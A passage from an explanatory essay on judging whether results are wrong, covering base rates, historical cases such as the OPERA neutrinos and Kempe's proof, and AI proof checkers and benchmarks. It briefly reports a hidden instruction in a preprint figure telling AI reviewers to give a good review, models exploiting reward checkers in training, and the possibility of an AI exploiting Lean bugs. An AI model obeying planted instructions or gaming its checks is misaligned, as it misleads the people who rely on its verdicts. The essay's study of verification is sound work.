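faulty results. If 5% of results are faulty, checkers would have to judge about 1,900 to include that many. At the rate of serious infection among the children in Flanders whom doctors had judged not seriously ill, it would take about 54,000 children. Where errors are that rare, researchers can plant some in copies of finished work or pool the records of many checkers, although pooling shows only how good the checkers are on average.

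The records should also separate reviewers' feelings from their stated criteria, as the study in Flanders did by asking doctors for both. Reviewers can apply their usual sanity checks first, then note which of the results that passed still make them uneasy. The second team can then examine those results alongside a random sample of the others that passed. A higher share of errors among the results that made reviewers uneasy would show that the feeling adds information beyond the checks they can explain.

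## Surprising results that are true and expected results that are wrong

Even with good records of catches and false alarms, a checker needs the base rate to know how likely a flagged result is to be wrong. Call the catch rate *c*, the false alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*. Of all the results checked, the check flags a share *cb* that are faulty and a share *f*(1 − *b*) that are correct, so the probability that a flagged result is faulty is

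*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table applies this to a check with a 70% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate.

| Results that are faulty before the check | Flagged results that are faulty | Passed results that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 25% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 86% |

A result flagged by this check is more likely to be wrong than right only if more than one in eight of all the results checked are wrong.

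A checker with a modest overall false alarm rate can also wrongly flag most of the surprising results that are correct. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 correct results are surprising, and that a checker who relies on expectations flags 18 of them along with 82 of the other 980. The false alarm rate is 10% overall but 90% for the surprising results.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light needs 2.4 milliseconds for the trip, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 61 nanoseconds sooner, or one part in 40,000. The team had analysed some 16,000 neutrino events. Random scatter alone would produce a difference that large only about once in a billion tries, but that figure didn't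 account for faults in the equipment.

Most physicists didn't believe OPERA's finding that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, and they had better reasons than respect for Einstein. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. If they had outpaced light by the margin OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before it. A defender could reply that the star's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, and that perhaps only energetic neutrinos go faster than light. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon answered that such neutrinos would lose much of their energy on the way by giving off electrons and positrons, but the neutrinos that reached Gran Sasso had not lost that energy.

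The team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses, and 20 neutrinos again arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mistake about when each neutrino had left within a long pulse. But the new run used the same clock and cables, so any fault in them would have affected both results.

Over the winter, the physicists rechecked the timing equipment and found a loose connector on the optical fibre that brought the GPS time signal to the main clock. The connector let less light through, so the receiver took longer to register the signal and the clock ran about 73 nanoseconds behind. The clock's oscillator was also slightly fast, which cancelled about 15 nanoseconds of the error. Measurements of cosmic rays that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector confirmed the fault and showed that it went back to 2008. After the corrections, the neutrinos' lead over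 light was 6.5 nanoseconds, too small to distinguish from zero.

Disbelief was right here, and physicists had it within a day. It took months of checking steps to find the cable.

### A sphere turned inside out

In the late 1950s, the mathematician Stephen Smale proved a theorem implying that a sphere can be turned inside out without tears or creases, provided the surface may pass through itself. According to Silvio Levy's *Making Waves* (1995), Smale's adviser, Raoul Bott, told him the result was obviously wrong.

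Bott had a reason. A circle can't be turned inside out under these rules. Someone who walks once around a circle anticlockwise makes one full turn to the left, and on the reversed circle they make one full turn to the right. Smooth bending can't change the number or direction of full turns, so it can't change one circle into the other. The sphere has a similar count, which is the number of times that arrows pointing straight out of the surface at every point cover all the directions in space. Smooth deformation can't change that number either.

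But on a sphere the count is the same before and after. A sphere turned inside out can be arranged so that every point sits directly opposite where it started. The arrow at each point used to point outwards and now points inwards, which on the opposite side of the sphere is the same direction in space as before. This doesn't work for a circle, because moving every point to the opposite side only gives the circle half a turn and leaves its outside on the outside.

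So Bott's check was a good one, but he used the wrong number. Anyone who worked out the count for the sphere, instead of carrying it over from the circle, would have seen that the objection failed. The correct count didn't show how to turn the sphere inside out, though, and several years passed before Arnold Shapiro worked out an explicit way.

### The four-colour proof

People accept a proof much more readily when everybody already believes the result. In 1879, the London barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Nobody had found a map that needed five. Mathematicians accepted the proof until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890.

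Kempe's main tool was swapping two colours to free one for a last uncoloured country. A red-green chain consists of a red country, every green country that borders it, every red one that borders those, and so on. Exchanging red and green throughout the chain never puts two countries of the same colour side by side. If the uncoloured country has five neighbours, coloured red, blue, red, green and yellow in order around it, removing both reds can take two swaps.

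1. If a blue-green chain links the blue neighbour to the green one, it walls off the second red neighbour from the yellow one. The second red can safely become yellow.
2. If a blue-yellow chain links the blue neighbour to the yellow one, it walls off the first red neighbour from the green one. The first red can safely become green.
3. Make both swaps, and red is free.

Each swap is safe by itself, but the two walls can cross at a blue country. The first swap may then turn part of the blue-yellow wall red, so the second swap is no longer safe. Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which the method fails.

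That map can still be coloured with four colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976 that every map can be. Testing the theorem on maps could therefore not have exposed Kempe's mistake. A reader had to try step 3 on a map with crossing chains, and had little reason to do so if they already believed the theorem.

### The charge of the electron

Richard Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science* (1974) tells a well-known story about expectations in physics. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops in air, but his result was slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. In Feynman's account, each later measurement was a little higher than the last, until the results settled at the right value. Feynman said that physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for something wrong with it, while those who got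 a number close to his didn't look so hard.

The historical values don't form that staircase.

| Year | Source | Charge, in 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs | Below the modern value by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan, oil drops | 1.592 | 0.6% |
| 1928 | Bäcklin, X-rays | 1.599 | 0.2% |
| 1929 | Birge, review of the evidence | 1.591 | 0.7% |
| 1941 | Birge, review of the evidence | 1.602 | 0.01% |

Millikan's figure for the electron's charge stood for about 15 years with few precise rivals. Then Erik Bäcklin's X-ray method, which didn't depend on the viscosity of air, gave a value about two thirds of the way from Millikan's to the correct one. The next year, Raymond Birge's standard review still recommended a value slightly below Millikan's. Physicists closed the rest of the gap in the 1930s, when they measured the viscosity of air again. The charge calculated from an oil drop varies as the viscosity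 to the power 3/2, so a viscosity 0.4% too low is enough to explain a charge 0.6% too low.

Feynman was right that Millikan used the wrong value for the viscosity of air, but he was wrong that later measurements of the electron's charge rose gradually. Later experimenters may also have had the motive Feynman described, but we can't tell from these numbers, because anyone who reanalysed Millikan's drops with his viscosity would have got his answer however honestly they looked for errors.

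### Unwelcome conclusions get more scrutiny

Psychologists have better evidence for the habit Feynman described. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had students use a paper strip to test their saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Students whose strip indicated the deficiency took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one concluding that it deters murder and one concluding that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study that supported their view was better done, even though the researchers had swapped which method went with which conclusion for half of the readers.

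Extra suspicion can make people reason better. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (2002) gave people a card puzzle that most fail because they look for cases that fit a rule instead of cases that would break it. People did far better when the rule implied that they would die young.

Michael Mahoney (1977) came closest to measuring how much reviewers' expectations affect whether they catch errors. He sent 75 journal reviewers versions of one manuscript with the same methods but different results. The manuscript accidentally contained a technical mistake. The groups were small, but about 71% of reviewers noticed the mistake when the results contradicted their school of thought, compared with 25% when the results supported it.

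It makes sense to look harder at a result that is more likely to be wrong. The reviewers' behaviour is harder to defend, because a mistake in the methods section is there whatever the results are. Physicists sometimes prevent the problem by hiding the answer from themselves. When Frank Dunnington measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in the 1930s, the result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He had a machinist set the angle only roughly, and didn't measure it exactly until he had finished the rest of the analysis.

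### Startling proofs from AI

For a long time, people who disbelieved startling mathematical claims were nearly always right. In June 2011, Gerhard Opfer announced a solution to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, but experimentalmath.info soon reported that it appeared to be unsound. If 95% of such claims are wrong, they belong in the bottom row of the first table, where even a result that passes the check is probably wrong. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man* reports that Aaronson was willing to bet $200,000 against Blum's proof in 2017.

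By late 2026, AI systems had changed this for one class of claims. The clearest example is two proofs of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made. In simplified terms, it is about a dial that always reads between 0 and 1 and many on-off switches that affect it in groups of limited size. According to the conjecture, if the reading varies much, flipping some single switch must make a noticeable difference on average, however many switches there are. This implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

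Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2019. Aaronson says in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he expected it to hold up, because it covered the earlier results he knew a proof would have to cover and used the concepts he thought it would need. He then worked through the whole paper, taking some standard facts on faith, and thought it was great. Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, and Keller and Klein retracted the paper.

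The second proof came from a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and that Lean accepted it. This time Aaronson believed the proof before he understood it. His reasons, given in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), were that Lean had certified the proof and that experts had gone over the argument and understood it. Four of those experts had already written it up for others in Blanc, Docter and colleagues' *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026).

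Aaronson had always thought the conjecture was true, so its plausibility supported the wrong proof as much as the right one, and the two cases differed in what he knew about the steps.

Other AI proofs reached conclusions that experts didn't expect. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n* to some power. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible power was 2. An OpenAI model proved that it is 9/4. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported that OpenAI's models also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many theorists had relied on that hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. A reader who judged either proof by its conclusion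 would probably have rejected it.

On 20 November, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. Five days later, his working assumption was that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary. If 5% of such proofs were faulty (a figure chosen only for illustration), they would belong in the top row of the table, and nearly three out of four alarms about them would be false.

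The lack of retractions is weak evidence, since Kempe's proof survived for eleven years and most of these results had been public for only weeks. The certificates are stronger evidence because a program has checked every inference. But Aaronson warns that Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses. A second checker reduces this risk. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the matrix proof from scratch and running it through two separate checking programs, both of which accepted it.

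None of this helps a stranger who has written an uncertified proof with a chatbot. Such claims are probably still correct about as often as they used to be.

### Which of Aaronson's tests still work

Aaronson's 2008 list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong used only the text of a paper. He left out who wrote it because he saw a danger of elitism in judging by names. His 2026 working assumption depends on the source and its record, and many of the signs in the text no longer distinguish good proofs from bad ones.

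The signs about presentation have most clearly stopped working. AI models typeset well whether or not the mathematics is right, and correct proofs can be very hard to read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved the conjecture, with a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz complains that the paper is impossible to read without AI help, that its citations are often irrelevant, and that it uses earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results don't rule out its approach. The last two complaints would have counted as signs of a wrong proof in 2008.

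When a paper doesn't mention a consequence of its own proof, that used to be a reason to look for a mistake, but it no longer means much either. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, relays a *New Scientist* report on the paper about multiplying matrices. Two outside mathematicians, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one of its steps also settles an old question about how large a circuit has to be to tell whether every item in a list is different. The paper never pointed this out, but Zamir is confident that the consequence is correct.

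The test of whether the techniques seem too weak, which depends on an expert's sense of how hard a problem is, has also become somewhat less reliable. Aaronson had never expected that proving *any* power above 2 for matrices would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A related warning sign is a paper full of technicalities without a new idea. It relied on the assumption that somebody would already have found a solution by routine methods, which was reasonable when only people were trying. The November 2026 formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long.

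Two tests still work as well as ever. The first is whether an argument would prove something known to be false or contradict a proved limit. If so, the argument is wrong, whether a person or a machine wrote it. This test requires separating what is proved from what is only believed. In 2025, a reviewer might have rejected a fast method for 3SAT because it would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was only a conjecture. The second test is whether the author has understood the question. It may matter more now, since Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means.

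### When to reject and when to look closer

A flag justifies rejecting a result if the check almost never flags correct ones. Suppose that only 5% of results are faulty, but the check wrongly flags one correct result in 1,000 instead of one in ten. A flagged result then has a 97% chance of being faulty. Support reactions that add up to only a tenth of a building's weight justify rejection in this way, and so does a counterexample to a proof. The reviewer has to send the work back even if nobody has found the faulty step.

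With weaker alarms, it depends on what a closer look costs. If *p* is the probability that a flagged result is faulty, a closer check that would settle the matter is worth making when

(1 − *p*) × value of a true result > cost of the check.

When 95% of similar results are wrong and a new one fails the check in the first table, examining it fully is worthwhile only if a true result would be worth at least about 134 times the effort. Aaronson could therefore fairly decline to spend weeks on every claimed proof that P ≠ NP. When only 5% are wrong, a true result has to be worth only about 1.4 times the effort, and dismissing it unread is usually a mistake.

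The objection to a result is often the easiest thing to check. Bott's objection depended on one number, which a topologist could work out for the sphere in minutes. The objection based on the 1987 supernova took one multiplication, and it got stronger when physicists examined the obvious reply. An objection that nobody can turn into a calculation or an example, such as a feeling that the methods are too weak, is a reason to read the proof more closely but not to reject it.

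When everyone expects a result, there may be nothing to prompt a check. A checker who examines only what looks wrong will never reach a proof like Kempe's, so checkers need to spend some of their close-reading time on results that nobody doubts, preferably picked at random.

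## How well AI models check whole answers and single steps

AI models don't get tired, so they could closely read much of what people skip, including results that nobody doubts. To be useful, they have to find errors without rejecting too much correct work. They have become much better at this since 2022, but in tests they still have some of the same weaknesses as people, especially when checking their own work.

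### Training on answers and training on steps

Developers train models to check mathematical solutions in two main ways. They can train a model to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, which is cheap because a computer can compare the answers with a key. Or they can pay people to mark each step and train the model to predict the marks, which also show where a solution went wrong.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on each step with feedback on only the final answer, using school word problems. Both led to about the same share of right answers, but a right answer can come from bad reasoning. In the best earlier system, 14% of the solutions with right answers contained a reasoning error. Uesato and colleagues cut this to 3.4%, which required either feedback on the steps or a checker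 whose verdicts resembled that feedback.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People marked about 800,000 steps, stopping at the first wrong one in each solution. A checker trained on these marks estimated the probability that each step was right, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 95% each would score 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The researchers had a model attempt each of 500 problems up to 1,860 times, and used this checker and another trained on final answers to each choose one attempt per problem. The checker trained on steps chose a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and the one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer was right for 69.6%.

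Some of that gap could arise because grading by answer key gives credit to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their best step checker supplied all the labels. They trained some new checkers on where the first error was and others only on whether there was one. The checkers trained on the location still did better, so knowing where the error is helps even when the labels for whole solutions are equally reliable.

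Human marks are expensive, so developers soon began using a model to label steps instead. They have the model finish the solution many times from each step, and they label the step by how often it reaches the right answer. The label can mislead because it depends on the final answer, and a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that checkers trained this way were worse at locating errors than those trained on marks from people or from another model acting as a judge. Several published step checkers also tended to give their lowest score to the last step, which contains the answer, so they had apparently shifted back towards judging the result.

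In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 model mainly with rewards for correct final answers. DeepSeek had tried step checkers but abandoned them because steps are hard to define and label, and a model in training learns to exploit a checker's mistakes. But most proofs have no final answer to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a checker to read a whole proof, list its faults and then score it. This checker could get the full reward by giving the correct score and inventing faults to justify it, so they trained a second checker to test whether the listed faults were real. The quality of the lists, as rated by the second checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

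### Finding the first wrong step

In *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution. Experts checked 3,400 solutions written by AI models and either marked the earliest error or found no error. The table covers the easiest and the hardest of the four sets of problems. An error counts as caught only if the model names the exact step, which is a stricter standard than flagging a faulty result.

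| Checker | Catch rate, school problems | False alarm rate, school problems | Catch rate, olympiad problems | False alarm rate, olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic step labels | 32% | 8% | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen checker, trained on Lightman's human labels | 53% | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, a general model | 70% | 9% | 45% | 34% |
| o1-mini, a general model that reasons at length before answering | 89% | 2% | 75% | 8% |

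Human labels gave better results than automatic ones, although the first two checkers also started from different models. The larger improvement came from o1-mini, which had no special training in marking steps. All four checkers are now old. Their ranking suggests that a model's ability to check depends heavily on its ability to do the mathematics.

Some of the same solutions reached the right answer despite a wrong step, so checking only the final answer would have missed the error. Experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions to school problems and 51.8% of those to the olympiad problems, which were the hardest set.

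Checking steps has a cost that the table doesn't show, which is that false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will reject a correct proof of 50 steps

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of the time. To bring this below 5%, it can't wrongly reject more than about one step in 1,000. A developer can make the checker more lenient, but it will then pass more wrong steps too.

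Many weaker AI checkers accept steps that are wrong. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 checkers on solutions that leading models of that year had written for recent, open-ended problems. People spent more than 500 hours marking the steps. The weaker checkers accepted nearly every step, right or wrong, so their low false alarm rates were little evidence that they could tell the two apart.

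### Grading whole proofs

In early 2025, models were very poor at grading proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experienced human judges mark AI solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two models marked the same solutions and gave up to 20 times as many points as the judges did. A few months later, Dekoninck and colleagues published *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 proofs with human verdicts. The best model now agreed with the human verdict about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for a second human judge.

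Models can also be useful graders when they only have to compare proofs. In the same work, a model made several attempts at each problem, and a model judge chose the best by comparing them in pairs. This raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 47%. A judge that scores every proof too highly can still pick the better of two, as long as it overrates both by about the same amount.

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Sheng, Lyu and colleagues used one model to judge the final answer and four more to look for one kind of fault each: generalising from a special case, leaving a logical gap, relying on a rough approximation, or miscalculating. A solution passed only if all five judges accepted it. Scores were as much as 65.5 percentage points lower than when only the final answer was judged, and even OpenAI's o1 scored below 10%. Giving each judge one thing to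 check resembles Fagan's inspection checklists.

That experiment shows how often a right answer hides bad reasoning, but not whether a model catches more errors by reading a proof whole or in sections. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. The researchers had a model read the same proof several times and rejected the proof if any reading reported an error. In another version, the model concentrated on one section in each reading. Both methods found more errors than a single reading. Huang and colleagues also checked the stronger models' apparent false alarms, which such a strict rule should make more common, and found that most were real errors the human markers had missed. Some of the benefit of dividing a proof probably comes from reading it more often, so a fair comparison has to give both methods the same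 number of readings.

A grader can do well on a balanced test, but when correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs it passes may still be wrong. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Their AI system tried 700 of Erdős's problems that were listed as open, and its own checker passed 212 of the attempts. Of the 200 that experts could clearly grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were correct mathematics that didn't answer the question Erdős had meant to ask, and 13 correctly answered the intended question.

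The checker's catch rate is unknown because nobody graded the 488 attempts it didn't pass. If all of them were wrong, it caught 488 of 625 flawed attempts, or 78%. That would be a respectable rate, but more than two thirds of the attempts that passed were flawed. The checker still saved the experts a lot of reading.

Authors can also try to influence an AI grader through the text it reads. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with an instruction for AI reviewers to give a good review, written in one of its figures in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The scientific sleuth Nick Brown found it, and the publisher later retracted the paper. Such an instruction targets the overall verdict. It would be harder to use against a grader that has to name a wrong step, because somebody can check whether the step is wrong.

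### Rough estimates and absurd questions

Models used to be bad at the rough estimates that engineers rely on. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan et al., 2021) presents a collection of questions like the one in its title, which is about a conference. The models of the time were wrong by a factor of about 100 on average, even after special training.

More recent models estimate far better but are still poor judges of their own uncertainty. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for ranges that should contain the true value 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 65% of the time. If a model used such a range as a sanity check and rejected everything outside it, it would wrongly reject about 35% of correct results instead of 1%. The researchers raised the coverage to 99% by adjusting the ranges based on the models'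 past misses. An organisation that keeps a record of its own estimates could do the same.

Noticing that a question makes no sense is a different skill. In *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave models problems with absurd or contradictory details. The models could often recognise the absurdity, but when asked to solve the problem they tended to calculate an answer anyway. So a model that calculates that there are 7.5 children on a bus may report that answer unless someone also asks whether it is possible.

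Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help models say when a question can't be answered. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues removed a necessary fact from ordinary problems, like asking what some apples cost at $2 each without saying how many there are. Models trained to reason at length often mentioned early on that something was missing, but continued for pages without concluding that it was. Models without this training gave much shorter replies and more often said that the question had no answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar effect in *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested 20 models on questions they should decline to answer, including some with false premises. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average.

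False premises are harder to recognise when they look like ordinary mathematics. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered problems from 2025 competitions so that they asked for proofs of false but plausible statements. GPT-5 did best, but still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models are much stronger at mathematics, which should help them find counterexamples, but these results are a good reason to ask a model whether a statement is true before asking for a proof.

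### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

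OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised one error affected three papers and suspected people would find more.

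At least one withdrawn manuscript, like Kempe's proof, reached a conclusion that experts would expect, so the conclusion gave no reason for suspicion. According to its title, objects called Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces are algebraic, as the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, predicts. OpenAI describes the fault as a wrong sign in one step, and somebody probably found it by reading the steps. But somebody could instead have noticed a conflict with another result first and then traced it back to the sign.

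According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not. This is weak evidence that the code helps, because the three papers share one error and so count as one case, and a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance of having no code. A better argument for formal proof is that a computer won't accept a step with the wrong sign.

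A paper can also come with code that doesn't cover its main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never said otherwise. So somebody has to compare the formal statement with the paper, as with any formal proof, and run the code. As of mid-November, nobody had done this systematically for the whole release.

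Comparing a formal statement with the intended theorem can be a big task. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked the most complicated ones. By far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If one of them described the wrong group, the theorem would probably be false and should then have no proof. This whole-result check would miss a mistake that left the theorem true or made it easier to prove.

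The reliability of papers without Lean code depends heavily on how well OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Suppose the model wrote a wrong but convincing proof for every problem it couldn't solve, and OpenAI's checks caught 99% of them. The remaining 1% would put wrong proofs in about 37 of the 372 groups, or one in ten. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer who tries thousands of problems needs a very high catch rate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

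Errors can also spread within the release because the papers use one another's results. Leech and colleagues point out that a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results in the release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. Checking that proof line by line wouldn't reveal a mistake in either result. Starting with the papers that the most others rely on would protect the most results.

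### Models checking their own work

People find fewer errors in their own work than in other people's, and language models seem to as well. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui put identical errors in either the model's own earlier output or a user's message. On average, the 14 models tested corrected 64.5% fewer errors when the errors seemed to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models could evidently recognise many of these errors but needed something to trigger a check.

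Shao and colleagues saw the same thing with proofs. When they asked their model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker could easily find faults. They changed this by rewarding the model for assessing its proofs accurately, including admitting their faults. Developers can therefore use training to reduce a model's bias towards its own work.

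The strongest models still have this problem, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six of them on tasks from its own work. Staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

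Both habits make it risky to count a model's review of its own answer as a second check. If the model stays with its first attempt, the review starts from the conclusion it is supposed to test, like a nurse who hears the dose before calculating it. And if the model prefers its own answer to a better one, showing it the better one may not help. But Epoch tested models on open-ended research, where quality is partly a matter of judgement. A model may give up a wrong answer more readily when a calculation or counterexample refutes it.

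Epoch's results also show that benchmark scores alone aren't enough for choosing a checker. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% in the hand grading, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

Using a different model as the checker removes a model's preference for its own work, but the two may still share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one collection of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and wrong answers are random, two wrong answers should match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A better model may therefore catch more errors on its own but add less than expected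 as a second check, because a larger share of the errors it misses are ones the first model also missed.

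## How to design a final check for an AI pipeline

A final check is better if it compares the answer with something the pipeline didn't produce, such as an outside estimate, a published total or the original request. Asking a second model whether the answer looks right is a weak check because AI models share mistakes.

### An example with three planted errors

Suppose someone asks an AI pipeline how much a fictional city's homes and businesses will spend on electricity in 2027. The pipeline's agents, AI models that can search and run calculations, look up the latest full-year figures, from 2025. The city has 600,000 people. Homes use 4,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per resident at 17 cents per kWh, businesses use 6,000 kWh per resident at 12 cents, and usage grows by 5% a year. The pipeline combines these figures in three steps.

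1. Homes in 2025: 600,000 × 4,000 × $0.17 = $408 million
2. Businesses in 2025: 600,000 × 6,000 × $0.12 = $432 million
3. Total in 2027: ($408 million + $432 million) × 1.05² = $926 million

A tester plants one error in each of three copies. In the first, the pipeline divides businesses' usage by 1,000, as if the figure were in watt-hours. In the second, an agent finds a figure of 3,400 kWh for homes' usage, which is 15% too low. In the third, the pipeline applies only one year of growth, so it gives the cost for 2026.

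| Copy | Answer | Expected range, $600–1,350 million | Usage within 3% of metered total | Restated question matches request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $926 million | Pass | Pass (0.8% low) | Pass |
| Unit slip | $450 million | Alarm | Alarm (60% low) | Pass |
| 15% error in homes' usage | $859 million | Pass | Alarm (6.8% low) | Pass |
| Wrong year | $882 million | Pass | Pass (0.8% low) | Alarm |

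### Recording the expected range first

The range comes from someone who hasn't seen the answer and uses different sources. Here, the checker finds that a similar city's utility collects about $1,500 per resident, which suggests a cost of 600,000 × $1,500 = $900 million. The checker should also look up the population separately, because if the pipeline and the checker used the same wrong figure, the answer and the estimate would be off in the same direction.

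The checker believes the estimate is within a factor of 1.2 of the true value, which gives a range of $750 million to $1,080 million. Such ranges are often too narrow, but a checker who keeps a record of past estimates can widen them, as Epstein and colleagues did with models' ranges. For each past estimate, the checker works out the factor by which both ends of the range had to move for it to just include the true value. With 19 past estimates, widening a new range by the second-largest of these factors should make it include the true value at least 18 times in 20, provided the new question is like the old ones. If that factor is 1.25, the $750 million to $1,080 million range becomes $600 million to $1,350 million.

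The width of the range matters even when a unit error is as large as a factor of 1,000. The error removes nearly all of the businesses' cost but doesn't change the homes' cost, so the answer falls by only about half. A range of a factor of two either side of $900 million would start at $450 million and just include the faulty answer.

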